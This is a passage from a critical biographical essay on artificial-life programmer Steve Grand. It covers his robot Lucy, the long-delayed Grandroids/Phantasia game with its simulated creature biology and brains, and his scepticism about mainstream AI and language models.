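
The theory was about the cortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain. Different areas of the cortex handle different tasks, such as sight, touch and movement, but their structure is broadly similar. Grand hypothesised that the areas start out much the same and become specialised because of the signals that reach them. *Robots*, a magazine article by Lacey, describes his aim as a machine that could organise itself into a series of more specialised machines, guided only by sensory information. If this worked, an engineer could repeat one design many times instead of designing separate systems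 for vision, hearing and arm control. In the norn's brain, by contrast, Grand and his colleagues had given each of the nine lobes a job in advance.

The job he studied most was changing coordinates. For example, suppose that a banana appears 10 degrees to the right of where the robot's eye is pointing, that the eye is turned 25 degrees to the left in the head, and that the head is turned 40 degrees to the right on the body. To reach for the banana, the robot needs its direction from the body:

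10 − 25 + 40 = 15 + 10 = 25 degrees to the right

The sum is trivial for a program that has the three angles as numbers. Grand wanted large patterns of nerve activity to do the equivalent without any program. He also suspected that a chain of such changes could solve the much harder problem of recognising an object such as a banana, whose image on the retina differs at every angle and distance. If successive areas of cortex could shift the image to the centre, turn it upright and bring it to a standard size, the last area would always receive roughly the same picture. But the brain would have to know how far to turn the image, and it is hard to tell which way up a thing is before knowing what it is. In 2007 Grand felt that he was "just about starting to get a handle" on this.

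Nason also reports that Grand thought every area of cortex must always be active, and that it generates its own signals when none arrive from outside. Grand believed this explained daydreams and inner monologue.

Grand set out these ideas in his second book, *Growing Up with Lucy* (2004). In a review for Times Higher Education, Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, called it a delight but raised one technical objection. Grand had tried to explain how the earliest visual areas of the cortex could represent a solid, integrated world. The prevailing view, from the work of Francis Crick and Christof Koch, was that this happens in deeper regions, where the brain's motor areas can help to compensate for movements of the eyes, head and body.

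Aleksander called his own point nit-picking, but it seems more serious. The sum above can't be done without the angles of the eye and head, so it matters whether an area of cortex receives them. Grand could perhaps have moved the process to a deeper area without giving up the repeated circuit. Aleksander agreed with Grand that people have more to fear from stupid machines than from intelligent ones.

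### Bananas, on a good day

Lucy eventually got a brain with 50,000 simulated neurons, about fifty times as many as a norn has. The Science Museum Group gives a figure of a hundred billion for a human, which is two million times as many as Lucy had. According to the group's catalogue entry, Lucy took several years to learn to tell a banana from apples, and did so "without any programming or human help".

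That wording is too generous, because Grand designed the network and the robot had no legs to go looking for fruit. It is fairer to say that he wrote no rule for what a banana looks like. Johnson says that Lucy learned to tell the shapes apart by trial and error and could do it "on a good day", a phrase Grand also used to Nason. A robot that guessed between two kinds of fruit would be right half the time, but none of these accounts gives a success rate, the number of trials or the conditions on a bad day.

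Grand himself was unimpressed that Lucy could recognise a banana. "Big deal," he said to Nason. The banana was a test of whether the network could recognise an object by its shape, but he pointed out that a few lines of code can find something yellow in an image. Thousands of simulated columns of neurons looked like overkill for that. Grand also volunteered that his methods "almost certainly" didn't match anything in a mammal's brain, though he thought he was getting a feel for some of the principles. If a robot can recognise a banana by methods that brains don't use, its success is poor evidence for a theory of the cortex.

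Lucy could also follow people with its eyes as they moved around a room. How We Get To Next repeats a claim that it was the most artificially intelligent robot of the early 2000s, but doesn't say who made the claim or how they compared the robots. It also reports Grand's own estimate that Lucy was about as intelligent as a frog. The reported results all concern vision, and show no sign of the imagination that Grand had set out to find or the desire that he had told Salon a mind needed.

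Grand was short of money throughout. A Dream Time fellowship from the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (NESTA), a British public body, let him keep building Lucy while he wrote the second book. In January 2004, Wilcox reported that he was living on the last of it, and that NESTA had awarded it more for the work's artistic merits than for its scientific promise. She found this weird, but a scientific funder would probably have wanted to see Lucy's success rates.

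Sources give different dates for the Lucy project. The Science Museum gives 2001 to 2006, but Grand told Salon in an interview published on 2 January 2002 that he had been working on it for two years, so he must have begun around the start of 2000, almost as soon as he left CyberLife. The fan-run Creatures Wiki lists the project as on hold from 28 July 2005 for lack of funds, which is the best date for the end of steady work. Grand never announced that he had given up. He had told Salon that he hoped always to be working on Lucy, and in 2007 he said the work would take "forever, unless I earn some money!"

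The robot is now in the Science Museum's permanent collection in London. Grand writes that this would have made his nine-year-old self very proud. The robot's object number is 2015-477, which suggests it arrived in 2015.

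## The United States, Grandroids and Phantasia, from 2006

Grand moved to the United States around the time he stopped working steadily on Lucy. He mentions the move on his autobiographical page but doesn't date it. According to the Science Museum's catalogue, he was building the robot in Somerset until 2006, so he probably left that year or soon afterwards. The move largely ended his old life among British scientists. By about 2015 he was living in Arizona near the Grand Canyon. According to How We Get To Next, he was programming alone there from half past seven in the morning until midnight, with no money from any scientific body. He doesn't mention an American employer and seems to have worked for himself throughout.

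His next project after Lucy was a game called *Sim-biosis*. Players of *Creatures* had brought up an animal that Grand designed, but in *Sim-biosis* they would build their own organisms from functional parts, so they would have to think about whether a body worked as well as how it looked. A player might, for example, connect a light sensor to a muscle so that the organism turned towards the light (this example is not Grand's). In 2010 Grand released the program as open source under the name *Simergy*. The encyclopedia on the website of Phantasia, his current project, still uses the old name in an entry called "The Simbiosis simulator".

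### Six months' money

By early 2011 Grand had gone back to animals with brains. In February an announcement on the gaming site GOG (2011) quoted him as saying he had recently had "what I hope is the scientific breakthrough I've been looking for". The new game, *Grandroids*, would use the same basic idea as *Creatures*, but in three dimensions and with real physics. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, he promised "real alien life forms" made from simulated brain cells, chemical reactions and genes, and raised more than $50,000.

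The money was never quite enough. In *Testing 1,2,3…*, a thread on the project's forum, Grand recalls being sure that he could write a simple replacement for *Creatures* in a year, with what most people would consider six months' money. He has since had to stretch it over about thirteen years, or roughly $4,000 a year. His closest friend has supported him, and he jokes that he should have got a job at Walmart.

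Backers got a rudimentary demo in April 2014. Around 2015 Grand told How We Get To Next that he hoped to release a commercial product "before there's a new president", meaning during 2016, but he didn't manage it.

He blames the delay mostly on his own ideas. He writes that he could have finished the simple game, but then had some "quite big and important" new ideas, which his backers encouraged him to pursue. In *Grandroids Investors Versus Customers* (2016), an article on the independent games site Cliqist, he gave a slightly different reason, that the project had grown because of new technology he wanted to include. His posts suggest another cause as well. He was the only programmer, and he has spent a lot of his time on user interfaces, website code and upgrades to Unity, the commercial game engine on which the project runs.

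Early supporters were very enthusiastic. Abnormal Diversity's *Watching A God At Work* (December 2011) called it incredible to watch new life being made. By 2016 some had lost patience. Grand had moved his updates to a private site for backers and had not posted on his Kickstarter page for two years. The first Cliqist article divided backers into investors, who accept the risk, and customers, who expect the product, and argued that Grand's delays were good news. Grand posted a public update at about the same time. One reader of Cliqist's *Steve Grand Addresses Lack of Grandroids Kickstarter Updates* (2016) was glad that he was still working, but found it "kind of a drag" to follow updates outside Kickstarter. Another agreed that needing one more username and password could make an active campaign look dead.

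On Grand's own forum, some members take part of the blame. One recalls that Grand had offered years earlier to give the creatures cute eyes and stop there, but that the backers "wanted the deluxe brain". Another member, foggygoofball, called the wait a "hell of a way to get an audience to self-select", and people who are still on the forum after more than a decade are not a fair sample of those who paid.

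In September 2024 Grand renamed the project *Phantasia*, after the ancient Greek word for imagination, and opened a membership website. Newcomers pay $5 a month or $50 a year, and the original backers get the game free. The creatures live in the gardens of a rectory in a fictional English village, where a local society looks after neglected animals from old children's books. In *Welcome back part 3*, Grand describes plans for four gardens, including a Narnia and a home for dragons, but says the grounds are "more or less wasteland at the moment".

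### Bodies that can fall over

A norn walked by playing a sequence of pictures, so it couldn't trip. The new creatures, which are four-legged and now look something like alpacas, have to push their feet against simulated ground and keep their balance. Grand explains in *Phantasian Biology 101*, a series of lessons on the website, that each one has 34 pairs of muscles. The two muscles in a pair pull against each other, as the biceps and triceps do. If both tighten, the joint stiffens, and if both relax, it bends under its own weight. A leg therefore may not end up where the muscles were pulling it, so the brain needs sensors in the joints to report the actual angle.

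Grand spent years getting the creatures to walk at all. The physics software he uses was meant for explosions and falling barrels, and he still adds extra forces to stop the creatures from toppling over, which he compares to training wheels. He calls this cheating, the word he had used about *Creatures*, and says he does as little of it as he can.

He also simplifies vision. A home computer couldn't process a full picture for every creature, so the program gives each creature a simple description of an object, such as tall, rounded, fleshy and spiky. A norn received a signal that already meant "food", but a phantasian (Grand's name for the new creatures) has to learn which descriptions go with food, and may then guess that a similar-looking object is also edible. This is a harder problem than the norns had, but much easier than that of the robot Lucy, which had to start from a camera image.

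In another lesson of *Phantasian Biology 101*, Grand describes a chemistry that works much as the norns' did. The creatures have about 800 genes, compared with about 320 in a norn. He first tried using a genetic code modelled on DNA, along with enzymes whose function depended on their structure, but dropped both because he found them too hard to work with.

Most of the drives now have two uncomfortable ends. For hunger, a receptor produces −1 when the creature is very full, 0 when it is neither full nor hungry and +1 when it is very hungry. If *c* is the level of the hunger chemical, from 0 to 1, the simplest rule that fits these three points is

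output = 2*c* − 1

The creature's discomfort is the size of this number, ignoring the sign. Grand keeps the sign because the brain needs it to detect some changes. If *c* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the output goes from −0.2 to +0.2. The discomfort is 0.2 both times, so without the sign the brain would not detect the change.

Grand acknowledges that the creatures need little of this biology. They could grow without eating, and nothing in a virtual world runs out unless somebody programs it to. He included digestion partly because people expect living things to struggle, and partly because chemistry is a convenient way to compute things like hunger. The second is a good engineering reason, but Margaret Boden's objection to calling norns alive also applies to the phantasians.

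### Finding food that is out of sight

A norn's brain chose one action for the whole animal and aimed it at an object in view. A phantasian's brain has many maps, each of which handles one thing, such as where the eyes are pointing or where the creature is. The clearest explanation of how the maps fit together is in *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*, where foggygoofball attempted a summary and Grand replied at length.

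Each map has a present state, which Grand calls yin, and a desired state, which he calls yang. It also has an "affect layer", which learns how the drives usually change when the map is in a given state. The map uses this to predict which of the states it has experienced would be most comfortable. Sometimes it can bring that state about directly. If looking far to one side is uncomfortable, for instance, the map that controls the eye muscles can make the eyes look straight ahead. Maps further from the muscles have to send requests to the maps below them, which may be working toward a different state.

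Suppose a phantasian is hungry and can't see any food. A high-level map has learned that eating reduces hunger, so it sends requests to go to where the creature last saw food and to eat it. The first request goes to a map of the wider territory, which plans a route that avoids rough ground and places where frightening monsters live. Once the creature reaches the right area, a more local map plans a path around obstacles. Lower maps turn the path into a direction, then into a rate of turn and a series of poses, and finally into pulls on the muscles.

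The creature often can't see its destination, because Grand had to limit its range of vision. In an old design note that foggygoofball quotes in *Self organizing maps*, Grand explains that the program would otherwise have to check hundreds of objects many times a second. The creature therefore relies on landmarks over long distances, and it never receives its absolute position in the world. It works out most of its local position by combining the directions of its eyes, head and body, the same calculation Grand had wanted Lucy's cortex to do. He found that the creatures' joints were too sloppy for this to be accurate enough, so he gave them some help.

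Requests travel down through the maps, while reports travel up and become more abstract. One low-level map may signal that the eyes point left and another that the head points right, and a higher map can combine these signals to represent that the creature is looking straight ahead. The creature can also look at one thing, such as a nearby tree, while thinking about another, such as the food. Objects that resemble what it wants are more likely to attract its gaze. When it reaches the food, a bite takes effect only if its mouth is close enough to the object it is thinking about. The food's chemicals then go directly into its bloodstream and its hunger falls. The high-level map becomes more likely to favour eating next time, while lower maps may learn that the walk was long or that the monsters were unpleasant.

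In this explanation Grand leaves out how a map learns which requests will produce the desired state. He calls that "a whole other kind of learning", and it may well be the hardest step.

A creature that sets off for food it can't see is doing something no norn could do, but it is less clear that the creature is imagining anything. Grand says the purpose of *Phantasia* is to find out how neurons and chemicals can come to imagine the future, but the affect layer predicts only how familiar states will feel. To imagine an outcome before acting, a creature would also have to put together a situation it had never been in and judge it.

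### How much of it works

Around 2015, according to Grand, the creatures could hunt throgs, small green hopping animals named after those in A. K. Dewdney's book *The Planiverse*. A creature that couldn't see any throgs would remember where it had last seen some and plan a route across its island. At night it slept and dreamed to consolidate its memories. How We Get To Next reported that the creatures could only hunt and eat, and described them as rather unimpressive on the surface.

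The first build on the new website came out around the turn of 2025, with two families of creatures. In *We're back in business!*, Grand reports that they walked into walls too often, became fixated on things and had trouble "even learning to eat". Babies often looked dead for a few minutes and then came to life, and he had no idea why. One member couldn't get the creatures to do much with mushrooms except kick them around.

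This seems a step backwards from hunting throgs, and Grand doesn't explain the difference. The adults in the new build started out knowing nothing, as if they had just been born, so they may have lacked experience the earlier hunters had gained. They also had little to learn from. Grand had written in *Quick update thingy* in late 2024 that the creatures had almost nothing to interact with, which made everything seem "pretty boring and pointless".

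Phantasia's *Biology*, an entry in the project's encyclopedia, calls the creatures "far more complex than any other artificial life form yet created". This may be true, but complexity does not make them a success, and Grand marvels at how complicated their biology is "given how stupid they still are". Foggygoofball makes stronger claims than Grand does, crediting them with empathy for their families and meaningful thoughts about their world. Grand called Foggygoofball's summary mostly right, but Foggygoofball had been studying the code for only about a week and expected to be 40 to 80 per cent accurate. Hands, swimming, flight and an understanding of spoken words are still to come.

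### Shoelaces and chatbots

Although his own progress has been slow, Grand remains sceptical of faster methods. In the interview of about 2015, he responded to warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. He said the fears were in many cases "unfounded nonsense", because they assumed that the automation now called AI would somehow lead to sentient, generally intelligent beings. He compared human-like thinking to the tip of an iceberg, which couldn't stay afloat without the part underwater, such as learning to walk or to recognise one's mother. He likened progress in AI to jumping a foot higher than everyone else on the way to the moon.

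Grand said that chess was trivial compared with sitting on a chair. He had just taken out the rubbish in a wind, and had shifted the empty boxes around so that the wind blew them against his chest. "Now that is intelligence," he said. He would believe that somebody had solved AI when a machine learned to tie its own shoelaces without anybody having designed it for the task.

Grand's argument leaves much of the warnings unanswered, because a machine could do a lot of damage without being sentient. The article also mentions the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wanted people to stop building artificially intelligent robots because they might suffer. Grand's argument doesn't answer that concern either, since he is trying to make a creature with a body and uncomfortable drives.

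He has since applied the same view to language models. In the brain lesson of *Phantasian Biology 101*, Grand asks ChatGPT what a brain does and considers the answer pretty good. But he says ChatGPT was basically copying thousands of people, doesn't know what a brain is, and has "nobody home". He also complains that researchers who hope for artificial general intelligence look for a single answer, such as Bayesian statistics, and often define intelligence as "the thing that mathematicians do". On Phantasia's forum, apparently in spring 2026, he agreed with a member who called autonomous vehicles "a deeply terrible idea". He does use AI-generated pictures on his website, because he can't draw or afford an artist, and Phantasia's *Policies* includes an apology to the artists whose work trained the image generators.

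General-purpose models have gone much further without Grand's approach than his iceberg metaphor would suggest, at least in work that consists of text and symbols. They have no animal body and nothing like a norn's chemistry, yet by late 2026 they could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do mathematical research. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. That is hard to describe as copying, because there was no human disproof to copy.

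Robots have made some progress with shoelaces too. In 2024 Google DeepMind showed two robot arms tying a shoe's laces, after training on many demonstrations by people who operated the arms. Grand could fairly say that this fails his test, because the arms were trained for that task. But even a robot that passed would only have shown that it could learn a fiddly skill. A proof or a tied shoelace is evidence of what a machine can do, and both sides of this argument agree that a machine might do a great deal without being sentient. Grand thinks that sentience depends on how the parts are organised, and no test of performance can confirm or refute that.

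### Five creatures and some mushrooms

In 2025 the Guardian compared Grand to Colin Ritman, the fictional programmer in "Plaything", a *Black Mirror* episode about a 1990s game with digital life forms. Grand says in *Ooh, apparently I'm still alive!* that he came across the article by chance and had never seen the series.

Grand had hoped to release a new build every month or so. Version 0.0.3, which he offered in *Hotfix(es)* as a cure for crashes on reloading, seems to be the last one he left up. Around mid-2025 he published a much larger update and then withdrew it. In *Build 0.1.0*, he explains that it wasn't ready and that he couldn't face comments on it yet. Most of the work had gone into the user interface, but he had also changed how the affect layer learns, returning to a technique he had invented for *Creatures*. Phantasia's *Project Dashboard* describes the new method as using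 short-term and long-term memory, so it is almost certainly a version of the norns' paired weights. The same list of changes includes a fix for creatures whose heads kept growing.

Apparently in late 2025, while wondering what to tell a seminar of ocean ecologists, Grand described what he had as "an ecosystem with five creatures in it! And some mushrooms." He hoped to release another build by Christmas. In *Er, unexpected snag!*, an undated post apparently from early 2026, he wrote that heart surgery had interrupted the work and there was still no new build. He intended to find a less stressful way to continue.
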